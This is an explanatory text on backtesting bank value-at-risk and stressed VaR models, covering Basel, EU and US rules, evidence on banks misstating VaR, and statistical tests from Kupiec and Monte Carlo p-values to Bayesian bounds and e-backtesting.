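The best evidence on incentives suggests that banks short of capital understate their VaR. Begley and colleagues compared each bank with itself over time and controlled for conditions common to all banks in each quarter. When a bank's equity capital fell by one standard deviation, it had 1.17 more breaches in the next quarter, more than twice the sample average of 0.54. Its reported VaR also responded less to past market volatility.

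They also found that banks just above the four-breach limit had almost five times as many breaches in the next quarter as banks just below it. They argue that a bank already under scrutiny has less to lose from further breaches. Clustering could also explain some of this difference, because a bank with five recent breaches is more likely to be in a turbulent market or to have a model that is slow to adjust.

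Evidence that banks overstate VaR deliberately is less direct. Perignon and colleagues estimate that Canadian banks overstated VaR by between 19% and 79%, and attribute this partly to extreme caution. Berkowitz and O'Brien observe that the three US banks with the most excessive VaRs had less modelling experience and generally simpler models than the others. Managers who distrust a model may well add a safety margin, but a crude model can also produce a high VaR without anyone intending it.

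### How a reviewer can separate the causes

A reviewer should first repeat the backtest with clean profit and loss. If breaches then occur at about the expected rate, the VaR was reasonable and the extra income had hidden them. If there are still none, the reviewer should compare the VaR with the volatility of the clean results, for example over the previous 60 days. For normally distributed results, a correct 99% VaR is about 2.3 times their standard deviation.

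A ratio that stays at four in all markets suggests deliberate caution or simple addition of the desks' VaRs. The reviewer can tell these apart by comparing the bank's total VaR with the sum of its desks' VaRs and by checking the desks' own breach counts. A ratio that is high after a turbulent period and falls as old data drop out of the model suggests that historical simulation is adapting slowly, in which case cutting VaR proportionally would be a mistake.

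An overstated VaR may still rise and fall with risk. At all four US banks with data from before the 2008 crisis, gains or losses tended to be larger on days with a higher VaR, with correlations from 0.05 to 0.41. During the crisis, the correlation was close to zero at two of the five banks, the two with the highest breach rates.

Near-breaches help distinguish luck from an overstated VaR. With normally distributed results and a correct VaR, a year without breaches should still contain about five losses between 80% and 100% of VaR. The chance of none is only 0.4%. The check is weaker if the distribution has fatter tails, because losses then spread further beyond the VaR. For a Student's t distribution with four degrees of freedom, a common model of such tails, the expected number is about 2.5 and the chance of none is 8%.

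US banks must disclose their three largest trading losses each quarter, so outsiders can make a rough version of this check. *US banks’ loss-to-VAR ratios fell in Q3* reports that the largest loss averaged 84% of VaR in the third quarter of 2022, down from 105% in the second. If VaR were correct and results were normally distributed, the average would be about 100%. The article suggests that banks may have made their models more conservative, but models that were slow to adjust to a calmer quarter would produce the same fall.

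Wang and Deng used near-breaches differently, cutting every VaR forecast by the same percentage until a plausible number of breaches appeared. They had to cut Bank of Montreal's VaR by 80% to get ten breaches in 1,268 days, a period in which a correct model would average about 13. Since the bank lost money on so few days, a reviewer would need to repeat the exercise with clean results before concluding that its VaR was five times too high.

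## Can a stressed value-at-risk model be backtested?

A bank can't backtest stressed VaR by counting breaches on ordinary trading days, because stressed VaR is a forecast of losses in a crisis. An ordinary year will usually contain no breaches, whether the crisis forecast is accurate or badly wrong. Basel rules therefore leave stressed VaR out of the backtest. A reviewer can still check parts of the calculation, such as the stress period and the data behind it, but these checks can't confirm a 1% breach rate in the next crisis.

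### How banks calculate stressed VaR

Stressed VaR applies the market movements of a past crisis to a bank's current portfolio. The Basel Committee's *Revisions to the Basel II market risk framework* (2011) defines it as a ten-day VaR at 99% confidence, with the model calibrated to a continuous twelve-month period of significant financial stress relevant to the portfolio. The bank must calculate it at least weekly, and its supervisor must approve the period. The Committee considered twelve months around the losses of 2007 and 2008 suitable for many portfolios.

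Suppose the bank with the 10 million VaR uses historical simulation. It takes the daily changes in interest rates, share prices and other risk factors during the stress year, and works out what today's portfolio would have gained or lost on each of those days. The 99th percentile of these losses, say 20 million, is the one-day stressed VaR. Many banks then multiply by the square root of ten to get a ten-day figure, here about 63 million.

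The Basel Committee introduced the stressed value-at-risk requirement in July 2009, according to its *Adjustments to the Basel II market risk framework* (2010), and banks had to comply by the end of 2011. It did so because most banks' trading losses in the financial crisis had far exceeded the minimum capital requirements, and because it wanted those requirements to depend less on current volatility.

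Stressed VaR did not replace ordinary VaR. The capital requirement became the sum of two parts:

$$C = \max(VaR_{t-1},\ m_c\,VaR_{avg}) + \max(sVaR_{t-1},\ m_s\,sVaR_{avg}).$$

Here $sVaR$ is stressed VaR, the averages cover 60 business days, and both multipliers, $m_c$ and $m_s$, are at least three. With a ten-day VaR of 32 million and a stressed VaR of 63 million, the bank needs about 285 million of capital.

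### Do the rules require a backtest?

The Basel Committee's 2011 standard backtests only ordinary VaR, but the result can add up to one to the multipliers on both ordinary and stressed VaR. Five breaches of ordinary VaR would raise both multipliers to 3.4 and increase the bank's capital requirement by about 38 million. Two thirds of that increase would come from stressed VaR, even though the backtest doesn't cover it.

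EU law follows the same design and also requires banks to review their stress period at least once a year and tell their supervisor the outcome. The European Banking Authority, which writes detailed rules for EU banks, also focuses on the choice of period. Its *Guidelines on Stressed Value-At-Risk (Stressed VaR)* (2012), still in force, begin with how to identify and validate the period. The UK kept the EU requirements when it left.

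The US rule, *Risk-Based Capital Guidelines*, has separate requirements for VaR and stressed VaR. Banks must be able to support their choice of stress period with evidence. The rule requires validation of internal models to include some backtesting, but it prescribes a daily comparison with profits and losses only for ordinary VaR. That comparison sets the multiplier for both measures.

### Where stressed VaR remains in use in late 2026

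The Basel Committee's newer standard replaces both VaR and stressed VaR in the main capital calculation with expected shortfall calibrated to a period of stress. But *Topics on the Fundamental Review of the Trading Book* (Balter, 2021) explains that Basel standards aren't automatically binding. The largest financial centres have been slow to adopt this one. The dates below come from the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) .../... amending Regulation (EU) No 575/2013* (2026).

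| Jurisdiction | New rules for internal models |
|---|---|
| Canada, Japan | Already adopted |
| EU | Apply from 1 January 2027 |
| UK | Expected in 2028 |
| US | New proposal in March 2026, with no start date |

Banks in the EU, the UK and the US that use internal models for market risk capital therefore still calculate stressed VaR in December 2026. In the EU, some may do so until the end of 2029. A European Commission regulation lets a bank whose capital requirement would rise under the new rules multiply the new requirement by the ratio of the old one to the new one. If the old rules give 100 million and the new ones 130 million, the multiplier is 0.77 and the requirement returns to 100 million. The bank recalculates the ratio every three months, so it must keep doing the old calculation, including stressed VaR if it previously used an internal model. According to the Commission's *Commission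 adopts temporary adjustments to Basel III Market Risk Rules*, this arrangement was conditional on the European Parliament and the Council raising no objection.

Even where the new rules apply, many banks have given up internal models instead of moving to expected shortfall. Wood (2026) reports in *Already under FRTB, some banks hope for modelling reprieve* that Bank of Montreal and UBS chose the supervisors' standard formula. In Europe, the temporary relief has done little to encourage banks to use models, according to *Permanent FRTB reforms seen as vital for IMA adoption* (Bautzer, 2026). The EU rules may also change again. Wilkes (2026) reports in *EBA could release FRTB recommendations before year-end* that an October workshop discussed changes to the default risk charge and to the test that compares model results with hypothetical profits and losses.

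Expected shortfall calibrated to stress is just as hard to test on ordinary days, and its multiplier still comes from the ordinary VaR backtest.

### A forecast that applies only in a crisis

Ordinary VaR is a forecast for the next day, whatever the market is like. The Basel Committee's *Interpretive issues with respect to the revisions to the market risk framework* (2011), a set of answers to banks' questions, describes stressed VaR as the figure the current model would produce if the bank were experiencing relevant financial stress. It is a conditional forecast:

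$$P(\text{loss} > sVaR \mid \text{stress like that of the chosen period}) = 1\%.$$

The forecast doesn't include the probability of such stress. If stress occurs on a share $w$ of days, and $q$ is the breach rate on all other days, the long-run breach rate is

$$w \times 1\% + (1-w)\,q.$$

With one crisis year in twelve and almost no breaches in between, the long-run breach rate is 0.08%, so a backtest that assumes a 1% rate every day has the wrong null hypothesis.

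Suppose stress doubles the scale of losses, so a correct one-day stressed VaR is twice a correct ordinary VaR. On ordinary days, the results should be as follows.

| | Normal losses | Student's t losses, four degrees of freedom |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a breach on one day | 0.00016% | 0.085% |
| Expected breaches in 250 days | 0.0004 | 0.2 |
| Chance of a year without breaches | 99.96% | 81% |

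After a year without breaches, Kupiec's statistic is the usual 5.03, so the test rejects at the 5% level. It would reject this perfectly calibrated stressed VaR in at least four years out of five, and each rejection would show only that the year wasn't a crisis.

The lack of breaches doesn't support the stressed VaR either. If a crisis would actually triple losses, the bank's figure is a third too low, but losses on ordinary days are the same as if the figure were right. A year without breaches is therefore equally likely in both cases and is not evidence for either.

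Comparing daily losses with the full ten-day figure makes breaches even rarer. Even with the fat-tailed distribution, the bank would expect about one breach every 400 years.

The significance of a breach on an ordinary day depends on how losses are distributed. If losses are normal, a correct stressed VaR would almost never be breached on such a day, so the bank should suspect an error in the figure or a sudden change in the market. With the fat-tailed distribution, about one year in five contains such a breach, so a single one is weak evidence of either.

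Backtesting on ordinary days can detect a stressed VaR only if it is very low. If the bank reports 15 million when the correct figure is 20 million, it still has a 94% chance of a year without breaches if losses are normally distributed, and a 54% chance if they are fat-tailed. If it reports 10 million, the same as its ordinary VaR, both chances fall to 8.1%. But the backtest then only checks whether the figure is high enough for ordinary markets, which the ordinary VaR backtest already does.

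### Replaying past crises

Testing the conditional forecast requires stressed market conditions. A reviewer can recreate them by replaying the chosen stress year on today's portfolio, then count the days on which the simulated loss exceeds the one-day stressed VaR. Holding the portfolio fixed also removes fees and intraday trading from the results.

Replaying the stress year doesn't independently test the forecast, because the bank has already used those days to calculate it. If the bank sets stressed VaR equal to the third-largest loss of that year, the replay will produce exactly two breaches, assuming no ties, even if the year was a poor choice or the model leaves out important risks. A different count would reveal a programming error, but getting two breaches doesn't show how well the model would perform in the next crisis.

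The replay is more useful when the model fits a distribution to the stress data. For example, a bank might assume that losses are normally distributed when losses in the stress year follow a Student's t distribution with four degrees of freedom. If the bank gets the standard deviation right, the replay should average 3.8 breaches instead of 2.5. A single year of data can rarely reveal this error.

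A reviewer can learn more from comparing the size of losses than from counting breaches. Many models estimate the change in an option's value from its sensitivity to small price movements, and these estimates can be inaccurate when prices move a lot. The reviewer can reprice the whole portfolio for the worst days of the stress year and compare the results with the model's estimates. A large gap reveals a pricing problem, even if the number of breaches is right.

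A bank can test the model on crises it didn't use for calibration. For stress testing, the 2011 standard suggests the stock market crash of 1987, the European currency crises of 1992 and 1993, the fall in bond markets in 1994, the Russian crisis of 1998, the end of the technology boom in 2000 and the mortgage crisis of 2007 and 2008. If today's portfolio, revalued using market moves from 1998, has many more breaches than the forecast allows, the bank has probably calibrated the model to too mild a period.

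Few breaches in the other crises would be less reassuring. A bank that has followed the rules chose its period because it was severe for its portfolio, so milder periods should produce fewer breaches. Six crises are also a small sample. If the next one comes from the same distribution of severity, it has a one in seven chance of being worse for the portfolio than all six. A replay at historical prices also doesn't show whether the bank could have sold its positions at those prices. The Basel Committee wants stress scenarios to include sharp falls in liquidity as well as price movements.

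### Choosing the stress period

A bank can recalculate stressed VaR for every twelve-month window in its data and see whether any gives a higher figure than the window it uses. It needs to repeat the search as its portfolio changes, because 2008 may be the worst year for a bank that owns shares but would have been profitable for one that had sold shares short.

For the second bank, the Basel Committee suggests applying the stress-year movements in both directions. A 5% fall in share prices is then also treated as a 5% rise, which hurts the short seller. Comparing the results with and without the reversed movements shows how much the figure depends on the direction of the original crisis. But markets often fall faster than they rise, so the reversed crisis may be less plausible than the real one.

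Even a relevant twelve-month period can include many calm days, because the Committee asks for a year that contains a significant stress, and the stress may have been shorter than the year. Suppose all of the largest losses fall within three months. The worst 1% of the year's days are then about 4% of the days in those three months. If only those three months were repeated, losses would exceed even a correctly calculated stressed VaR at about four times the stated rate. Replaying those months separately would show this concentration, which is hidden in the total for the year.

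The bank must also decide how to transfer an old price movement to today's market. Suppose a credit spread, the extra interest that a risky borrower pays, rose in one day of the crisis from 4 percentage points to 4.4. That is an absolute rise of 0.4 points and a relative rise of 10%. If today's spread is 1 point, applying the relative rise adds only 0.1 points, a quarter of what applying the absolute rise would add.

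The Basel Committee warns that using relative changes can make stressed VaR too low when spreads are small, and asks banks to consider adjusting for this. In separate stress tests for certain complex credit portfolios, it requires absolute changes unless the supervisor approves an exception. Calculating stressed VaR with both relative and absolute changes shows how much the choice matters, but past data can't establish how far spreads will move in a future crisis that starts from a different level.

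### The ratio of stressed to ordinary VaR

Dividing stressed VaR by ordinary VaR quickly checks the data, as long as both come from the same model, portfolio and horizon. In the example, the ratio is two. A ratio below one means the chosen crisis is milder for today's portfolio than recent markets have been, so the bank should look for a more severe period.

The ratio can change even if the portfolio stays the same, because ordinary VaR follows market volatility, often with a delay. To find the cause of a change, the reviewer can calculate both measures for last quarter's portfolio with this quarter's data, and then for this quarter's portfolio with last quarter's data.

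The ratio of stressed to ordinary VaR can't reveal an error that affects both measures equally. If the model omits a risk and understates each figure by 30%, the ratio doesn't change. A backtest of ordinary VaR may find such an error, because both calculations use the same positions and pricing methods. This is the main way the ordinary backtest helps validate stressed VaR.

A backtest of the ordinary VaR is of limited help in judging the stressed VaR if the ordinary VaR gives more weight to recent days. The Basel Committee allows this weighting for ordinary VaR but says banks should not use it for stressed VaR. An ordinary model can therefore pass its backtest because it reacts quickly to volatility, which the stressed calculation does not. If the ordinary backtest has no breaches either, the reason may be that excess caution or fee income is hiding errors in the model.

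### Risk factors without crisis data

Some of today's instruments didn't exist in the stress period. A bank that holds shares in a company founded in 2015 has no 2008 prices for them, so it needs a proxy, such as a share index. The 2011 standard requires the supervisor to be satisfied that a proxy has a good track record for the actual position.

If the company's share price follows the index but also has independent movements that are just as volatile, the index understates the share's volatility by 29%. The error is smaller in a portfolio of many such shares, because their independent movements partly offset one another.

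A reviewer can test a proxy by comparing it with the series it replaces on recent days when both exist. Large differences are a good reason to reject the proxy. Close agreement in calm markets is weaker evidence, because two prices that normally move together may separate in a crisis. The reviewer can also calculate how much of the bank's stressed VaR comes from positions with proxies. Treating missing changes as zero would be the worst choice, because it makes the position appear free of risk on those days.

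A similar problem arises when a new pricing model uses inputs that nobody recorded during the crisis. For its stress tests of complex credit portfolios, the Basel Committee lets banks reconstruct the missing values if they fit both the current pricing model and the prices observed at the time. Banks can test whether the reconstructed values are consistent by using them to recalculate those prices. But several sets of inputs may produce the same historical prices and imply different losses for today's portfolio.

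### From one day to ten

The 2011 standard lets banks calculate VaR over a shorter period and scale it to ten days, for example by multiplying one-day VaR by $\sqrt{10}$, or about 3.16. A bank that does this must periodically justify the method to its supervisor. Multiplying by $\sqrt{10}$ is exact if daily results are independent and follow the same normal distribution with an average of zero. These assumptions often fail in a crisis.

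If each day's result has a correlation of 0.1 with the previous day's, and no other correlation, the variance of the ten-day total is 11.8 times the daily variance instead of ten times. The correct ten-day figure is then about 9% higher than the one-day figure scaled by the square root of ten. Fat tails have the opposite effect. For a Student's t distribution with four degrees of freedom, the one-day 99% loss is 2.65 standard deviations. The sum of ten independent losses is closer to normal, for which the figure is 2.33, so scaling overstates the ten-day loss by up to 14%.

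Balter examined a similar formula that the new expected shortfall rules use to scale ten-day figures to longer periods. The formula is justified if the portfolio's value is a linear function of the risk factors, and changes in those factors are normally distributed and independent over time. For a broader family of distributions, Balter found that the formula gives an upper bound. This result still doesn't cover portfolios with large option positions, because their value is not a linear function of market prices.

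Directly comparing scaled and simulated ten-day losses can reveal these errors, but a stress year contains only 25 ten-day periods that don't overlap. Over that year, a correct 99% VaR should average 0.25 breaches and has a 78% chance of none. The exact test for overstated VaR needs 299 independent periods without a breach, or about twelve years of such stress.

### Overlapping ten-day losses

Banks can obtain more ten-day losses by starting a new period every day. A year of 250 days then gives 241 periods, but each shares nine of its ten days with the next. If daily results are independent and equally volatile, consecutive ten-day totals have a correlation of 0.9. The correlation falls by 0.1 for each additional day between starting dates and reaches zero when the periods no longer overlap.

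When ten-day periods overlap, a single very bad day belongs to as many as ten of them and can cause ten breaches in a row. If those breaches were counted as independent, they would look like very strong evidence that the model understates VaR. Christoffersen's test would also find strong clustering, even though the overlap alone caused it.

Overlap also makes records with no breaches more common. If the 241 periods were independent, a correct 99% VaR would have an 8.9% chance of no breaches. With normally distributed daily results, overlap raises that chance to more than 40%. The expected number of breaches is still 2.4, but the breaches cluster, so more years have none.

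The same overlap makes stressed VaR itself less certain when a bank calculates it from ten-day losses. The three largest losses may come from three consecutive periods that share eight days. The 99% figure then depends on a single episode. A reviewer can detect this by listing the dates behind the largest losses or recalculating the figure without the worst few days.

To correct a test for overlap, a reviewer can simulate daily results from a correct model, form overlapping ten-day totals and find how often each breach count occurs. A cut-off from these simulations can control the rate of false rejections if the simulated daily results are realistic. Even with this correction, the 241 ten-day totals from one crisis are not independent observations.

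### StressVaR for hedge funds

StressVaR, a different measure from stressed value-at-risk despite the similar name, does have a published breach backtest. Coste, Douady and Zovko (2009) developed it in *The StressVaR* to help investors choose hedge funds, which often don't disclose their positions and report returns only monthly. It has no role in bank capital rules.

The method first selects market factors, such as share prices or interest rates, that explain a fund's recent returns. It then uses the long history of each factor to predict how much the fund would lose in extreme markets. StressVaR is the largest predicted loss across the selected factors plus an allowance for risk specific to the fund. A fund founded after a crisis can therefore have a high StressVaR if it invests in markets that fell sharply in that crisis.

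Coste and colleagues tested StressVaR on 1,060 hedge funds from February 2003 to June 2009, using 172 factors with data going back to 1987. It had fewer breaches than several common VaR measures, and smaller excess losses when breaches occurred. Fewer breaches could simply mean that StressVaR is higher, and the researchers accept that it may overstate risk. They consider its ability to separate risky funds from safer ones more important than its breach count.

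## Can a different test of the same breach record do better?

A different test can bring the rate of false rejections to the intended 5%, but it can't provide more evidence from a record without breaches. A correct 99% VaR model has no breaches in 8.1% of years, so any test of the breach record that always rejects a model after such a year will reject correct models at least 8.1% of the time. Newer tests help mainly once breaches occur, or when a supervisor checks the same record repeatedly.

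### Exact p-values

An exact p-value is the sum of the binomial probabilities of all breach counts at least as extreme as the observed one. For a year with no breaches, it is 8.1% in a one-sided test for overstated VaR and 100% in a one-sided test for understated VaR.

A two-sided test also needs a rule for comparing low counts with high ones. The usual rules give different p-values for an empty year.

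| Rule | Counts at least as extreme as zero | Exact p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Rank counts by likelihood ratio | 0, and 7 or more | 9.5% |
| Double the smaller one-sided p-value | not applicable | 16.2% |
| Rank counts by distance from the expected 2.5 | 0, and 5 or more | 18.9% |

All three are above 5%, so Kupiec's test no longer rejects the model when the probabilities are correct. The exact version of his test rejects only at seven or more breaches, so its actual size is 1.4%.

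### Monte Carlo p-values

Simulation can bring the test's size to exactly 5%. Christoffersen and Pelletier use Jean-Marie Dufour's method, which compares the test statistic from the bank's record with statistics from records simulated under a correct model. These records are easy to simulate because the null hypothesis fixes the only unknown, the breach probability. For Kupiec's statistic and an empty record of 250 days, the method works as follows.

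1. Calculate the bank's statistic, which is 5.03.
2. Simulate 9,999 records of 250 days with a 1% chance of a breach each day, and calculate the statistic for each. On average, about 137 records have seven or more breaches and a higher statistic than the bank's. Another 811 or so are empty and tie with it.
3. Draw a random number between 0 and 1 for the bank and for each simulated record. A tied record counts as more extreme if its number is at least as high as the bank's.
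4. Add one to the number of more extreme records and divide by 10,000.

If the bank draws 0.9, about 81 of the tied records count as more extreme, and the p-value is 2.2%. If it draws 0.2, about 648 count and the p-value is 7.9%. In an empty year, the test rejects when the bank's number is above roughly 0.55, which happens 45% of the time. These rejections, together with those for records with seven or more breaches, give the test a size of 5%.

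The formula that Christoffersen and Pelletier print for this step appears to be wrong. It counts every tied record at least once and some twice, which would put the p-value of an empty year between 9.5% and 17.6% and could give other records p-values above 100%. A program should count each tied record at most once.

Correcting the size removes more than half of the power that Kupiec's test seemed to have against overstated VaR. If the true breach rate is 0.1%, the corrected test rejects in 35% of years instead of 78%. At 0.5%, it rejects in 13% instead of 29%.

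The choice of statistic still matters. The score statistic has the same value for zero and five breaches, so an empty record ties with many more simulated records. A Monte Carlo version of the score test rejects only 6% of empty years, although its overall size is also 5%.

Dufour's method is more valuable for clustering tests such as the geometric duration test, which otherwise reject far too many correct models.

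### Adding noise to the breach count

Ziggel, Berens and colleagues (2014), in *A New Set of Improved Value-at-Risk Backtests*, break ties more simply. Their coverage statistic is the number of breaches plus a tiny random number,

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} I_t + \varepsilon,$$

where $\varepsilon$ follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.001. The noise separates records with equal counts but is too small to change the order of records with different counts. The analyst simulates the statistic under a correct model and takes the critical value from the results.

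For a 5% test of overstated VaR with 250 days, the critical value is about 0.0003. With an empty record, the statistic is pure noise and falls below this value 61.7% of the time. The test is therefore equivalent to the randomised test described in the discussion of empty records and has the same power.

Ziggel and colleagues report power only for understated VaR, which they consider more relevant in practice. They simulated 10,000 records for each case and used simulated critical values for every test. The table shows how often tests at the 5% significance level rejected a 99% VaR when the true breach rate was 1.5%.

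| Test | 252 days | 1,000 days | 2,500 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kupiec | 9.4% | 30.4% | 61.7% |
| Breach count with noise, two-sided | 13.1% | 34.1% | 64.1% |
| Breach count with noise, one-sided | 19.2% | 44.7% | 74.7% |

Most of the improvement comes from one-sided testing. The signed version of the score statistic already allowed this, although Ziggel and colleagues present it as an advantage over existing methods. They also describe the Basel red zone as a special case of their one-sided test.

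### How evenly are the breaches spread?

The same paper proposes a test for clustering. If the breaches fall on days $t_1, \dots, t_m$ of a record of $T$ days, the statistic is

$$t_1^2 + \sum_{i=2}^{m}(t_i-t_{i-1})^2 + (T-t_m)^2 + \varepsilon.$$

The sum is smallest when the breaches divide the record into equal parts and grows when they leave long stretches empty. The analyst simulates a separate critical value for each number of breaches, so the result doesn't depend on whether the count is right.

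Ziggel and colleagues apply the test only to records with at least two breaches. If exactly two breaches fall at random in 250 days, the squared gaps before, between and after them add up to about 31,200 on average. The test rejects randomness at the 5% level when that sum exceeds roughly 48,000.

| Days of the two breaches | Sum of squares | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 83 and 167 | 20,834 | pass |
| 100 and 101 | 32,202 | pass |
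| 10 and 240 | 53,100 | reject |

Two breaches on consecutive days in the middle of the year give an almost average test value and pass, while two breaches 230 days apart fail. Squaring the gaps gives most weight to the longest one, so the test mainly detects long calm stretches. This can be useful in a long record, where such a stretch may be a sign that the VaR was too high in one period and too low in another. The test is not a reliable way to tell whether two particular breaches form a cluster.

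The simulations confirm that the test needs a long record. In one experiment, the true breach rate was zero in the first quarter of the record, then 1.5%, 0.5% and 2% in the following quarters, for an average of 1%. The new test rejected 8.1% of records with 252 days, 22.5% with 1,000 days and 92.6% with 2,500 days. Christoffersen's independence test rejected 6.9%, 8.7% and 9.9%. The 252-day figures exclude records with fewer than two breaches, which made up 28% of the total. If those count as passes, the new test rejects 5.8% of all 252-day records, compared with 3.6% for a correct model.

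Ziggel and colleagues also combine the two tests, with a weight that the user chooses, but information about timing adds little when there are few breaches. For a 99% VaR with 1,000 days, a true breach rate 25% above the promised one and moderate changes in that rate over time, a count-only test at the 5% level rejected 15.9% of records, and the best combination rejected 16.3%. For a 95% VaR, which produces more breaches, combining the tests raised the rejection rate from 44.1% to 54.2%.

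The same limitation applies to tests based on the gaps between breaches. *Asymptotic properties of duration-based VaR backtests* (Malecka, 2022) derives large-sample distributions for two of these tests, so analysts need not simulate critical values. One test uses the Gini coefficient to measure how unequal the gaps are. The coefficient is about 0.497 for a correct 99% VaR, and clustering of breaches raises it.

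### Approximations for very rare breaches

The usual large-sample theory keeps the promised breach rate fixed as the number of days grows, so the number of breaches also grows without limit. Hoga (2018), in *Extending the Limits of Backtesting via the ‘Vanishing p’-Approach*, lets the promised rate shrink as the record gets longer. This gives a better approximation when breaches are rare even in a large sample.

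Hoga applies the idea to the Ljung–Box test for clustering. The test statistic's distribution depends on $Tp^2$, roughly the expected number of pairs of breaches a given number of days apart. If $Tp^2$ becomes large, the statistic follows a chi-squared distribution as usual. If it stays near a fixed number, the number of pairs follows a Poisson distribution, which describes counts of rare events, so the critical values must account for this.

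For a 99% VaR and 250 days, $Tp^2$ is only 0.025. With lags of up to five days, about 88% of records from a correct model contain no two breaches within five days of each other. A single such pair raises the statistic to about 40, far above the chi-squared critical value of 11.07. A nominal 5% test therefore rejects about 12% of correct models. An empty record has a statistic of 0.13 and passes whichever critical value the analyst uses.

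Hoga ran a million simulations for each setting and found that the Poisson-based critical values gave much more accurate sizes than the chi-squared ones. However, Hoga tested a 99% VaR only with 1,000 days, and the smallest promised breach rate tested with 250 days was 2%. Hoga did not compare power.

The study also examines false rejections caused by estimation error, which exact and simulated p-values usually do not account for. A bank must estimate its model from past data, so even a model of the right form produces slightly wrong VaR forecasts. When Hoga estimated a GARCH model from 1,000 earlier days, all the tests rejected more often, and the increase was larger when the test period was longer relative to the estimation period.

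### Bayesian bounds

Bayesian methods combine the record with a prior distribution, which describes how plausible each breach rate was beforehand. After 250 days without a breach, the updated, or posterior, distribution is proportional to

$$\text{prior}(q)\times(1-q)^{250}.$$

A beta prior with parameters $a$ and $b$ is convenient because the posterior is also a beta distribution, with parameters $a$ and $b+250$. The uniform prior, which treats every rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely, has $a=b=1$. The Jeffreys prior, a common default, has $a=b=0.5$ and puts more weight near 0% and 100%. The third prior below has $a=2.5$ and $b=247.5$, which gives the promised rate of 1% about as much support as one year of data would.

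| Prior | Average breach rate after the empty year | 95% upper bound | Probability that the rate exceeds 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.40% | 1.19% | 8.0% |
| Jeffreys | 0.20% | 0.76% | 2.5% |
| Centred on 1% | 0.50% | 1.10% | 7.5% |

The uniform prior gives almost the same upper bound as the exact method, because its posterior probability of a rate above $q$ is $(1-q)^{251}$. The Jeffreys prior gives a bound more than a third lower from the same data. A supervisor using the uniform prior would conclude that a breach rate of 1% is still plausible, while one using the Jeffreys prior would conclude that 1% is probably too high.

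The prior matters so much because the record rules out high breach rates but cannot distinguish well between low ones. A year without breaches is almost certain at a breach rate of 0.01% and still has a 78% chance at 0.1%, so how the posterior weights such rates depends largely on the prior. The choice of prior hardly matters with ten breaches in 1,000 days, where the uniform and Jeffreys priors give upper bounds of 1.69% and 1.63%.

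The Jeffreys upper bound is lower, but it doesn't guarantee 95% coverage at every breach rate. If the true rate is 0.8%, the bank has a 13% chance of a year with no breaches, which would give a bound of 0.76%, below the true rate.

The choice of prior matters even more when a Bayesian test compares a correct model directly with a wrong one. Suppose the alternative to a rate of exactly 1% is a rate between 0% and 1%, with every value equally likely. A year with no breaches is 4.5 times as probable under the alternative. If the alternative instead covers all rates from 0% to 100%, that year is 20 times as probable under the correct model, because most of the alternative rates would have produced many breaches. The same record can therefore count for or against the model, depending on which rates the alternative covers. A supervisor who uses a Bayesian test should set the alternative before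 looking at the record and justify it with evidence from similar banks or models.

### Betting against the model

An ordinary p-value is valid only if the analyst fixed the length of the record in advance. Supervisors, however, check the breaches every quarter, and a bank may check them every day. E-values remain valid under such repeated checks.

An e-value is a non-negative number whose expected value is at most one if the model is correct. It can be understood as the result of a bet at odds set by the model. Suppose a ticket costs 1 and pays 100 if there is a breach tomorrow. With a correct 99% VaR, the ticket is worth exactly its price. A bettor who starts with 1 and stakes a share $\lambda$ of the money each day has

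$$M_t = M_{t-1}\,(1-\lambda+\lambda e_t),$$

where $e_t$ is 100 on a breach day and zero otherwise. If the model is correct, the bettor can't expect to make money. A large gain is therefore evidence against it.

Ville's inequality implies that if the model is correct, the chance that the bettor's money ever reaches $1/\alpha$ is at most $\alpha$. A supervisor can therefore check every day, reject as soon as the money reaches 20, and still have at most a 5% chance of rejecting a correct model. The bettor may change the stake from day to day, as long as the choice depends only on the past.

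A bet that VaR is understated loses money on every day without a breach. A bettor who wants to bet that VaR is overstated buys the opposite ticket, which pays $1/(1-p)$, or 1.0101, on a day without a breach and nothing on a day with one. The table shows the best stakes for a bettor who believes the true breach rate has a particular value.

| Breach rate the bettor believes in | Money multiplied on a quiet day by | Money multiplied on a breach day by | Money after 250 quiet days | Quiet days needed to reach 20 |
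|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.990 | 2 | 0.08 | never |
| 0.5% | 1.005 | 0.5 | 3.5 | 595 |
| 0.1% | 1.009 | 0.1 | 9.6 | 332 |
| 0% | 1.010 | 0 | 12.3 | 299 |

The bettor who is certain there will be no breach does best in a year without breaches, but loses everything on the first one. Even this bettor's wealth is only 12.3 after 250 days and takes 299 days to reach 20, the same number of days the exact test needs.

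No fair bet can pay more than 12.3 after a year with no breaches. Such a year has a probability of 8.1% under a correct model, so a bet that paid more than 1/0.081 in that case would have an expected value above one and would no longer be a fair test of the model.

A year without breaches also makes it harder for a bettor with fixed stakes to detect a later deterioration. The bettor who believes in a 2% breach rate has 0.08 left at the end of the year and needs eight breaches on consecutive days to reach 20, while a new bettor with the same strategy needs five. A bettor can avoid this loss by staking nothing until past results justify a bet.

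### Using the size of the losses

In 2026 Wang, Wang and Ziegel published a method called e-backtesting, which applies this kind of bet to expected shortfall. Oestmann and Dickhaus (2026), in *On E-Backtesting*, extended it and estimated how much data it needs. For a 99% forecast, the daily e-value is

$$e_t = \frac{\max(L_t - \mathrm{VaR}_t,\,0)}{0.01\,(\mathrm{ES}_t-\mathrm{VaR}_t)},$$

where $L_t$ is the loss and $\mathrm{ES}_t$ is the forecast of expected shortfall. Suppose the bank forecasts a VaR of 10 million and an expected shortfall of 11.5 million. A loss of 10.3 million gives an e-value of 20, a loss of 11.5 million gives 100, and a loss of 13 million gives 200. The breach record treats all three days alike.

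Every loss below 10 million gives an e-value of zero, whether it is 9.9 million or 1 million. The method therefore uses more information than a breach count does, but only on days with a breach.

The bettor still needs a rule for choosing the stake. One rule is to choose the stake that would have worked best on past e-values. In a year without breaches these are all zero, so the bettor stakes nothing and the money stays at 1. A second rule is to compare past losses with today's forecasts. If the bank has lowered its VaR from 10 million to 6 million, an old loss of 9 million was not a breach at the time but exceeds today's VaR, so it can justify a stake. Oestmann and Dickhaus generally recommend dividing the initial money equally between the two rules.

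They also consider the threshold of 20 too strict in practice and recommend 3.5 for a 5% test, based on a rule by the statistician Glenn Shafer. When they simulated correct forecasts over 1,000 days, the money reached 3.5 in 3.7% of runs with normally distributed losses and 3.1% with a fat-tailed Student's t distribution. It reached 20 in less than 0.2% of runs.

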